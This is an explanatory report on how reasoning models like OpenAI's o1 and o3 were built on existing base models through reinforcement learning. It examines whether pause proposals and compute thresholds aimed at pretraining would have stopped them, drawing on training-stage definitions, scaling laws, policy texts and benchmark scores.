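# Reasoning models built on existing base models, and what they show about pauses defined by pretraining

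## Pretraining, post-training and the question the reasoning models pose

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model in stages. In the first and usually largest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text. The result is called a base model, and all later training is called post-training. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and some AI companies have proposed pausing or slowing work on the most capable models. Some of these proposals count only new pretraining runs, or rely on quantities that mostly track pretraining. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, released between September 2024 and April 2025, are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought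 before they answer. Their advance came mainly from further training of base models that already existed or were no stronger than existing ones, which raises the question of whether a pause on pretraining would have stopped them.

### From raw text to a reasoning model

Developers begin by splitting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Most companies keep their figures secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its own, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given an exam question, it may write an answer or more exam questions, since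 both are plausible continuations.

Many developers then continue next-token training on a smaller, more selective mixture of mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and long documents. For Olmo 3, this stage used 100 billion tokens, followed by another 50 or 100 billion to adapt the model to long inputs. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) calls the stage midtraining when the mixture keeps some general text and continued pretraining when it keeps none, and notes that in practice both are often just more next-token prediction. The difference hardly matters for a rule about pretraining, so "continued pretraining" can stand for both.

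The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example requests paired with good responses, supplied by people or other models. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but the loss is computed only on the response tokens. After this stage, the model answers a question instead of continuing the text as if it were an exam paper.

Reinforcement learning works differently, because it needs no model answer to copy. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the variant that matters most here. The model writes an attempt at a problem whose answer a simple program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code with a set of tests. A correct attempt earns a fixed reward, an incorrect one earns nothing, and the training program changes the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. *DéjàQ* (2026)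 writes the quantity to maximise as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \right]$$

Here *x* is the problem, *y* is an attempt by the current model π<sub>θ</sub>, and *r* is 1 if the attempt passes the check and 0 if it fails. The second term penalises drift from a reference model, usually the model at the start of the stage, and β sets the size of the penalty. A popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same problem and compares their rewards. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. The two right attempts are above that average and become more likely, while the six wrong ones are below it and become less likely.

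The formula has no term for reasoning. The check applies only to the answer, but training raises or lowers the probability of everything the model wrote before the answer too. If writing out intermediate steps, or going back over a doubtful one, makes right answers more frequent, training strengthens the habit. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) describes longer chains of thought before the answer as a known effect of such training at large scale. Longer chains require more computation when people use the model, because each token takes computation to produce. This computation, called inference compute, grows with the length of the chain and the number of attempts, and no training happens during it.

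### What pretraining loss measures, and why reinforcement learning leaves it alone

Developers judge a base model by how well it predicts text that it did not see in training. The usual score is the pretraining loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model, starting from "I", gives "really" a probability of 0.10, "like" 0.50 and "chocolate" 0.02, the negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91. Their average, 2.30, is the loss. A model that gave "chocolate" 0.04 instead would have a loss of 2.07, which is better. The loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. In the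 first case perplexity is 10, as though the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

Loss figures are comparable only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way. OpenAI therefore scored 13 of its base models on one fixed, held-out set drawn from its own code (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Comparison between companies is harder. The LessWrong writer Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. In the chocolate sentence, the losses for the three predictions add up to 6.91, and a tokenizer that spread the same total over six tokens would halve the average without improving the model. Dividing the total by characters or bytes instead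 of tokens removes this distortion.

Pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. The simplest reason is that reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss measures the raw pretrained model and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. If a base model solves a certain kind of problem once in twenty tries and its post-trained version solves it fifteen times in twenty, the base model and its loss are still unchanged.

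Scoring the descendant instead would not help much, since reinforcement learning has a different objective. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a training recipe for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. In it, continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise prediction error on given tokens, while reinforcement learning maximises a checker's score on text the model itself has written. A model can become far better at reaching right answers without getting any better at predicting the next word of a web page, and it may even get worse. Researchers call a rise in loss on ordinary text after fine-tuning "forgetting", and Liu and colleagues measure it this way.

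### A pretraining-only pause and its neighbours

A pretraining-only pause forbids new pretraining runs above some size or strength but does not restrict post-training of existing models. Size usually means the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Strength can mean the loss the base model reaches. The simplest form of the idea that OpenAI's chief scientist put forward in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, is a limit on loss alone, which would be a pretraining-only pause. The focus on pretraining came from the assumption that bigger pretraining was the way to more capable models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observes that efforts to regulate frontier AI in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China largely made this assumption.

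Other pauses sound similar but work differently. A pause that covers only pretraining would let a company that owns a base model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations spend another 10<sup>24</sup> on reinforcement learning, regardless of what the resulting model can do.

A pause on all training would stop companies from building reasoning models on existing base models. The first option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a pause of this kind, a temporary halt to any improvement of frontier models, including those a company keeps to itself. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models for outside customers. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and likewise does not single out a stage of training.

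A cap on total training compute applies to the sum of all stages. The company's total is 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> would allow the work but a cap of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> would not. If the rule restarts the count with each fine-tuning run, the company has used only 10<sup>24</sup> and could repeat the work many times.

A cap on capability applies to what a model can do, regardless of how the company made it. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities pauses certain research and development and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. Under such a rule, nobody knows whether the company's reinforcement learning is acceptable until they see the test results.

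### The test

Imagine that a pretraining-only pause had been in force while a given reasoning model was in the making. The model would have appeared anyway, at about the same time and about as strong, if four premises hold:

1. The new model needed no new pretraining run that the pause would forbid.
2. The gain over earlier models was large.
3. Post-training produced the gain.
4. No other clause of the pause would have caught the model.

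Whether a reasoning model needed a pretraining run that the pause would forbid depends on which base model it was built on, when that base model was finished, and how large or capable it was. A pause that begins in July does not affect a base model completed in June, and it may also allow a newer one that falls under the limit. The best evidence of which base model was used is the developer's own statement. When the weights are public, outsiders can check by comparing them. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* compared four blocks of weights bit for bit to confirm that two published copies of an OLMo 2 checkpoint matched. Post-training changes the weights, so a reasoning model will not match its base model exactly, but it will normally be much closer to it than an unrelated model would. For closed models there are only hints, such as a shared tokenizer, a shared knowledge cutoff,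 or remarks by staff.

Test scores from before and after are evidence of the size of the gain, preferably on many benchmarks and on problems written after the training data was collected. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, warn that test material left in the training data inflates scores, and that the usual filters miss reworded copies. A gain counts as large if it at least matches what a new generation of pretraining had usually brought. Since reasoning models use more computation per answer, a fair account includes the number of attempts and the length of the reasoning chains alongside the scores.

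Attributing the gain to post-training is the hardest part. The cleanest evidence is a comparison of models that share a base model and differ only in later training. Where no such comparison exists, a statistical estimate can substitute. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve...*, fitted a formula to 19 reasoning models with public weights. It predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number, from its release date and its base model's loss. The weight on release date estimates how fast models improve when pretraining loss is held constant. This is only indirect evidence about post-training, because the release date stands in for everything that improved over time without showing up in the loss.

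Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes that some reasoning models first went through supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought written by other reasoning models, which makes it ambiguous what should count as "reasoning training". If the model that wrote the chains of thought was built on a newer and stronger base model, part of the gain in the model trained on them comes indirectly from pretraining.

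The evidence for the remaining premise is the text of the proposal, read alongside the developer's figures. Many proposals have several clauses, so a model that a pretraining limit doesn't cover may still be subject to a limit on total compute or a capability test. Applying a limit on total compute requires knowing how many operations the reinforcement learning took, and whether the rule counts those used to generate the attempts as well as those used to adjust the weights.

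Even if all four premises hold, the historical record is an imperfect guide, because a real pause would have changed what companies did. Companies barred from pretraining would probably have moved staff and computers into post-training, and progress there might have been faster than it was. Ivanov expresses a related reservation about applying trends from ordinary competition to a world in which loss has a ceiling and post-training is one of the few ways left to improve.

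### Continued pretraining as the borderline case

Continued pretraining is hard to classify as either pretraining or post-training, though everything so far assumes that one can tell them apart. It has the training objective of pretraining, but it starts from a finished model, takes a fraction of the computation and is often done to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. There is also no agreed definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) places it between pretraining and post-training because it needs an intermediate amount of data and computation, Tu and colleagues treat it as a stage in its own right, and *Olmo 3* counts it as part of making the base model.

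Suppose a pause forbids new pretraining runs above 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations from 1 January. The previous autumn, a company pretrained a base model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, that took 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is over the limit, but the run took place before the pause began. In February the company trains the model on one trillion more tokens, of which 70% are general web text and 30% are worked mathematics, code and records of software agents carrying out tasks. It then applies reinforcement learning, and the resulting model is much better at programming than any the company had before. Did the company break the pause by training the model further?

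The February run used 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about an eighth of the limit, so it is legal if counted by itself. Eight more runs like it would also be legal, although the nine together would exceed the limit. If the rule instead adds the run to all the model's earlier training, the total is 6.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> and the run is illegal. But if that rule also counts reinforcement learning, it becomes a cap on total training compute. The pause could instead forbid all further next-token training of large models, which would ban both the February run and ordinary supervised fine-tuning, since they have the same objective. Under a limit on loss, the run's legality would depend on the test text, because a run like this might lower the loss on code a good deal and the loss on novels hardly at all.

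In practice, as in the example, the line between pretraining and post-training is blurred. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a 100-billion-token run in which the model trains only on the agent's own turns when the data are records of agents at work, as in supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) applies reinforcement learning during the middle stage. A company under a pause would have a strong incentive to choose whichever label was legal. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies reframe their work to escape it, and they would rather restrict some harmless work than allow work that speeds up progress. By that standard, the February run should count as forbidden.

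The same ambiguity affects the test, because a reasoning model may owe part of its gain to continued pretraining and part to the post-training that followed. Liu and colleagues separated the two by keeping the model family and the post-training fixed, varying only the middle stage, and giving a control model the same number of tokens of ordinary web text. Outsiders cannot repeat this on a closed model. If a reasoning model went through such a stage and nobody has measured how much that stage contributed, the test has two answers, depending on whether the pause forbids continued pretraining.

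## 2023 to mid-2024: pause proposals written while pretraining drove progress

Whether a pause would have stopped a given reasoning model depends partly on the pause's wording. The best-known wording comes from *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

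### What the proposals would have stopped

Read literally, the request covers any kind of training that makes a system more powerful than GPT-4, so a company that achieved this by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4 itself would have broken the pause. But other passages in the letter are about size. The signatories did not want to pause AI development in general, only to step back from "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". They endorsed an earlier statement by OpenAI that the most advanced developers should at some point agree to limit the growth rate of compute used for new models. They also wanted research to make existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable", among other qualities. A company that trained GPT-4 to solve more mathematics problems correctly could have cited that passage in its defence, even while breaching the main request.

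The institute narrowed its wording within days. On 31 March, its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the request as a pause on training "models larger than GPT-4". The institute's newsletter that day, *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), called it a pause on "training large models". "Larger" normally refers to the number of weights, and post-training can make a model more powerful without adding weights.

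The FAQ also shows why the wording shifted. One objection was that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Future of Life Institute replied that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for power, so a pause could, for example, apply to runs above some threshold. It added that the pause concerned only frontier runs by the largest developers. In 2023 those were pretraining runs, so the example amounted to a pause on pretraining alone. This is the clearest origin of the narrow reading of the 2023 proposals, although the institute offered the threshold only as an illustration and neither the letter nor the FAQ used the word "pretraining".

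PauseAI used the same phrase as the letter but defined it. In the 9 October 2024 version of its proposal, a model meets the definition if it has more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters (weights), if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or if its developers can expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's. The second condition caps total training compute, and the third caps capability.

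PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* explains that the group added the capability condition to catch smaller models that could be dangerous, because changes in training data, algorithms or "runtime usage" can improve performance a great deal without making a model larger. The group also supports pausing the relevant algorithmic and runtime improvements. It concedes that both measures would be hard to enforce, since nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, and software is harder to trace than hardware. The limits on size and compute would have been the easiest to enforce, so a pause with all three conditions could easily have ended up with only those two working.

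Perhaps for that reason, some readers took PauseAI to be concerned only with size. After reasoning models had appeared, Tan wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the group's approach rested on the assumption that stopping large companies from "training bigger models" would stop more advanced AI. That reasonably describes the parameter limit and enforcement by tracking chips, but it leaves out the capability condition.

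*Coordinated Pausing*, from September 2023, instead proposes a pause triggered by failed capability tests. The developer then halts current training runs of the model that failed and delays scheduled ones. This explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score comes from people's preferences between answers. The developer also stops deploying the model, restricts access to similar models and stops publishing related research. The pause extends to other developers' similar models, though the scheme leaves open whether to judge similarity by architecture, size, training data or compute.

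*Coordinated Pausing* is therefore the most explicit of these texts about post-training, but it has other gaps. It pauses nothing until a model fails the tests. It calls for a very high threshold for pausing, because a pause is intrusive, but does not specify that threshold. It also lets the developer use fine-tuning and RLHF during the pause to make the failed model safer, so someone would have to distinguish safety training from training that adds capability.

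### Why pretraining compute became the trigger

None of these proposals exempts post-training outright. The focus on pretraining came in when people asked how anyone would measure power in advance, and the answer at the time was to rely on scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relate a model's pretraining loss to the compute spent on it. A common form is

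$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$$

Here *C* is the number of operations, *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the loss above *L*<sub>∞</sub>, and another factor of ten would remove about 11% of what was left. The improvement per operation shrinks, but a developer can forecast it before paying for the run. The forecast holds only if the developer increases model size and data in suitable proportions. Caputo observes that this predictability gave companies the confidence to make very large investments and let regulators anticipate roughly what the next model would be like.

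Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the fullest case for using compute as a regulatory trigger. They argued that more training compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, though they did not think any of these links was exact. Larger models had done worse on some tasks, some abilities had seemed to appear suddenly as loss fell smoothly, and risk depends on who uses a model and how well society can defend itself. They called compute a very crude proxy for risk and wanted regulators to use it only as an initial filter, to decide which models to examine more closely.

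Its advantages were mostly practical. A developer can estimate a run's compute beforehand, whereas capability tests need a model to test. Outsiders can check the figure from the number of chips and the hours they ran, without seeing the data or the code. One Nvidia A100, a common training chip of the period, performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week at its full rate, so a run of 10<sup>25</sup> would occupy 5,000 of them for more than ten weeks, which is hard to hide. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost at roughly $7 million for 10<sup>25</sup> operations and $70 million for 10<sup>26</sup>, so a threshold at either level would spare small companies and university researchers. They also thought the measure was hard to evade, because a developer who cut compute while keeping the same methods would get a worse model. This last advantage is the most vulnerable, since it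 disappears if another method needs less compute to give the same capability.

Governments adopted the idea quickly. US Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It set a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and required the Secretary of Commerce to update the conditions regularly (Federal Register, 2023). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still gave that figure in the consolidated text of July 2026.

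Both thresholds triggered duties for developers but did not pause training. Developers who passed the American threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Those who pass the European one must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The thresholds also had different aims. The American one, 10<sup>26</sup>, was meant for future models, since Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported above it as of July 2024. Estimates already put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra above the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

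A recital to the EU AI Act counts fine-tuning towards total training compute, but Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count pretraining alone, for three reasons. Researchers had fitted the scaling laws to pretraining compute, so there was no evidence for a threshold on the sum of all stages. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case Heim and Koessler knew of apart from a small robotics model, so including it would hardly change the total. Many companies also fine-tune the same base model repeatedly, and measuring each version would be a heavy burden. The small share of compute used for fine-tuning reflected practice at the time, and nothing prevented developers from spending much more on post-training if it turned out to be worth the money.

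### How much people thought post-training could add

The best evidence on that question in 2023 came from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023). The paper reviewed "post-training enhancements", a wider category than post-training that includes fine-tuning but also giving a model tools, changing the prompt, organising several copies of a model into an agent, and choosing the best of many answers. These enhancements help on different tasks, and a ten-point gain on a mathematics test has no obvious equivalent on a test of general knowledge. To compare the gains, the researchers converted each one into the extra pretraining compute that would have produced it, which they called the compute-equivalent gain.

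The calculation starts with a model trained with compute *C* and measures its performance with the enhancement. The next step is to estimate *C*′, the compute at which a model without the enhancement would perform equally well. The gain is the ratio of the two:

$$\mathrm{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved the test score as much as five times the pretraining compute would have. Toolformer, for instance, was a model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests must be more than 20. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation.

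Where they had no such comparison, Davidson and colleagues sometimes interpolated. In one case, using about 200 times more pretraining compute had raised a mathematics score by 20 points, and a better way of training the program that checked solutions had raised it by 8. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, that 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200<sup>8/20</sup>, or about 8.

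Some of their estimates follow, with training compute given as a share of the original pretraining compute, and compute per answer as a multiple of the compute used without the enhancement.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
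| A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science and engineering, over 67 on mathematics benchmarks | 10% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own checked solutions to coding puzzles | Over 22 on a coding benchmark | 0.04% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning and RLHF (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 0.3% | 1 |

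Most of the gains Davidson and colleagues estimated were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and many to increasing it more than twentyfold. The training cost was typically below 1% of the cost of pretraining. Heim and Koessler reported that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals a little over one year of growth, and a twentyfold gain equals a little over two.

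The coding example is the closest in the table to how developers later trained reasoning models. The model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter ran the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the ones that worked. As in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check determined what the model learned from. But the estimate is generous, because the score counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeded, and the comparison was with a model that had received no fine-tuning for coding. The scientific text example is borderline because it used 10% of pretraining compute and a large body of papers, which makes it look much like continued pretraining. A strict pause on pretraining might have covered it.

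Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own for these estimates and relied on papers whose authors had reason to choose flattering benchmarks. Some of the larger models in the comparisons had been trained on too little data for their size, which made them easier to beat. When the researchers repeated the estimate for step-by-step prompting with more recent models, the gain was smaller. The ratio also becomes meaningless where extra pretraining barely helps, because even a modest improvement then corresponds to an enormous amount of compute. One fit for a mathematics benchmark gave a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues considered some of these fitted values implausibly high. The review is good evidence that substantial gains were available for little compute on particular tasks, but much weaker evidence about the size of any one gain. It also does not show that a model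 with a gain of 20 on one test was as good overall as a model with 20 times the pretraining.

Nine months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, Davidson and colleagues warned that a system that monitored large clusters of chips "would not identify post-training enhancements with low compute costs". They concluded that regulators should not look only at large training runs. They were concerned mainly about the many smaller organisations that could afford such enhancements, rather than the possibility that the leading companies would themselves move large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning.

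Heim and Koessler read the same evidence and were less worried. They accepted that enhancements could be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute, and suggested that regulators might set thresholds about a factor of ten lower to allow for future ones. But they expected such gains to be limited for the foreseeable future. They thought post-training would improve step by step and was unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute, because what it had learned in pretraining would remain critical. They also pointed out that some enhancements work better on larger models. A stronger base model keeps its lead if it gains at least as much as the weaker one.

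The compute estimates of the time supported their view. By the estimates that Davidson and colleagues used, training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and training GPT-4 about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, roughly 65 times as many. An enhancement worth 20 times the compute would not have closed that gap, even if it had worked on every task. But Heim and Koessler cited the review by Davidson and colleagues as support for a limit on what enhancements could add, and the review had not found one. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining enhancements would bring diminishing returns, but they had too little data to check, and they listed the existence of a ceiling as a question for future research.

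The argument about larger models also supports a pause less strongly than it supports a filter. A regulator can use compute to identify the most capable models if ranking models by compute also ranks them by capability, which remains true if post-training improves all of them equally. A pause is meant to stop the best models from getting better, so it would fail if every leading company improved its existing base model by the same amount, even though the ranking would not change.

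Heim and Koessler acknowledged that pretraining could become less crucial to a model's final capabilities, which would make compute a worse guide to risk. They expected any such change to happen gradually over an extended period.

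## September 2024 to April 2025: OpenAI's o1 and o3

The change that Heim and Koessler expected to be gradual began within months. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The finished o1 followed on 5 December. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3 (there was no o2) and published some of its scores, and on 16 April 2025 it released a model of that name. OpenAI's main model before o1 was GPT-4o, released in May 2024, eleven months before the o3 release.

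### What OpenAI disclosed about the training

OpenAI said little about how it made these models and did not name the base models it started from. In September 2024 it described o1 as the product of large-scale reinforcement learning and published two charts of o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam. Accuracy rose with the amount of reinforcement learning in one chart and with the time the model spent thinking in the other. The compute axes omitted the actual amounts, but they were logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by a similar factor.

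When it released o3, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had increased both the compute for reinforcement learning and the amount of thinking at run time by "an additional order of magnitude" (about tenfold), and that performance was still improving. It compared this with the pretraining of its GPT models, where more compute had also improved performance. It did not state the baseline for the increase, which was presumably o1.

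How much a tenfold increase matters for a cap on total training compute depends on how large the reinforcement learning stage was to begin with. If reinforcement learning for o1 took 1% as much compute as pretraining, the same stage for o3 took 10%, and the total rose by only 9%. If it took 10% for o1, it took as much as pretraining for o3, and the total rose by more than 80%. OpenAI gave no figure that shows which case is closer.

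Besides using more compute, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when and how to use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter. The model could also crop, rotate and enlarge images while reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese attributed the improvement over o1 mainly to the larger scale of reinforcement learning. McAleese was in a position to know, but the remark does not establish whether the base model also changed.

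### The scores

OpenAI mostly used tests with answers that a program can check. AIME 2024 is an American mathematics competition for strong school students, with 30 problems that have whole-number answers. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, with four options each, so guessing scores 25% on average. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix real bugs in open-source software, and a fix counts if it passes the project's tests. Codeforces hosts programming contests and gives competitors ratings similar to those in chess. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

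The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI, measured the scores in the last row. The others are OpenAI's own.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 preview, December 2024 | o3 as released, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9% (one attempt) | 74% (one attempt) | 97% (attempts not stated) | 92% (one attempt, no tools) |
| GPQA Diamond | 51% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 49% | 72% | 69% |
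| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1891 | 2727 | 2706 (with a computer terminal) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | About 31% (medium effort) | 76% (6 attempts), 88% (1,024 attempts) | 53% (medium effort) |

Differences in settings affect the comparison. For the April scores, OpenAI ran its models at high reasoning effort and used 477 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks, because the other 23 did not run on its systems. The preview's AIME score is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's December chart shows o1 at 83% on the same exam, which matches its September score when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. The fair comparisons are therefore 83% with 97%, from December, and 74% with 92%, from April.

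Extra attempts do not explain the gap between GPT-4o and o1. When OpenAI gave GPT-4o the same 64 attempts and took the most common answer, its AIME score rose only to 13%, far below o1's score with one attempt. But o1's attempts are much longer than GPT-4o's, so the two columns reflect different amounts of inference compute.

The gain was also uneven. The Decoder cites the researcher Andrej Karpathy's observation that o1 was no better than GPT-4o, and sometimes worse, on tasks with no clear right answer, such as writing and summarising. This would be expected if reinforcement learning on checkable problems caused the improvement, since a better base model would probably have helped with writing too.

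### Two models called o3

According to the ARC Prize Foundation, OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released in April was a different model from the one it had previewed in December, and that every setting of the released model used less compute than the version the foundation had tested. OpenAI had trained the preview on part of the public ARC-AGI practice set, but said it had not done so with the released model. It had also tuned the released model for use as a chat product. On ARC-AGI-1, the lower of the preview's two scores was 76%, while the released model scored 53% at medium effort.

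FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, shows a similar gap. The Decoder reports that the preview solved about 25% of the problems when other models solved about 2%. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped develop the benchmark, had thought that level was at least a year away. When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April, it solved about 10%. The two tests used different versions of the problem set, and OpenAI may have let its model run for longer. The released o3 still scored far above GPT-4o, but the most striking results of December 2024 came from a version of o3 that was never released to the public.

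The released o3 also had a later knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. OpenAI's developer documentation lists the cutoff as October 2023 for GPT-4o and o1 and June 2024 for o3. AIME 2024 took place in early 2024, so its problems and solutions could have been in o3's training data but probably not in the pretraining data of GPT-4o or o1. The 2025 exam is a better test because students took it after all three cutoffs. o3 scored 89% on it without tools and o1 scored 79%, a gap of 10 points, compared with 18 on the 2024 exam.

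### Clues to the base model in 2025

The later cutoff matters even more to the question of which base model o3 came from. Before OpenAI released o3, outsiders had to guess from o3-mini, a smaller model released in January 2025. The LessWrong post *What is o3's base model?* suggests that OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on material from o1 and then applied more reinforcement learning to the result. It rejects the theory that o3 was so much better than o1 because OpenAI had switched to a newer base model, such as GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, mainly on the grounds that o3-mini had the same late-2023 cutoff as GPT-4o and o1.

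Commenters on the post doubted that o3-mini was a reliable guide to the full o3, because OpenAI's small models might have had separate base models, or OpenAI might have trained an old small model to imitate the full o3. One of them added that a knowledge cutoff after 2023 for the full o3 would be convincing evidence against GPT-4o as its base. The released o3 had such a cutoff, but this is weaker evidence than the commenter thought, because a company can move a model's cutoff forward by continuing to pretrain it on newer text. An older cutoff is also weak evidence of an older base model. OpenAI lists October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4.5, which was a new and much larger base model.

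*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which OpenAI published in February 2025, describes a version of o3 from before the April release. It attributes the improvement over o1 to "further RL training", which suggests that the two shared a base model, or even that OpenAI continued training o1 itself. OpenAI tested this o3 on contests from late 2023 and 2024, all held after the model's training data ended, so its cutoff was in 2023, like GPT-4o's. Neither detail is conclusive, and "further" could also describe a longer run of reinforcement learning on a different base model.

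Prices give an independent hint about a model's size, because a larger model costs more to run per token. At the end of 2024, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and $60 for o1. This is only weak evidence that o1 was bigger, because a company can set prices well above its costs. OpenAI first charged $40 for o3, then cut the price to $8 in June 2025 and said the model had not changed. It charged $150 for GPT-4.5. OpenAI probably could not have sold o3 for less than GPT-4o if o3 had been close to GPT-4.5 in size.

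The available hardware was too slow to have trained a GPT-5-scale base model for o3, which rules out the boldest version of the newer-base theory. A commenter on *What is o3's base model?* noted that each whole number in the GPT series had meant roughly 100 times more compute. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a GPT-5 on that pattern would need 2 × 10<sup>27</sup>. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about the largest then available, could perform some 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months and would have needed about 20 months for the full run.

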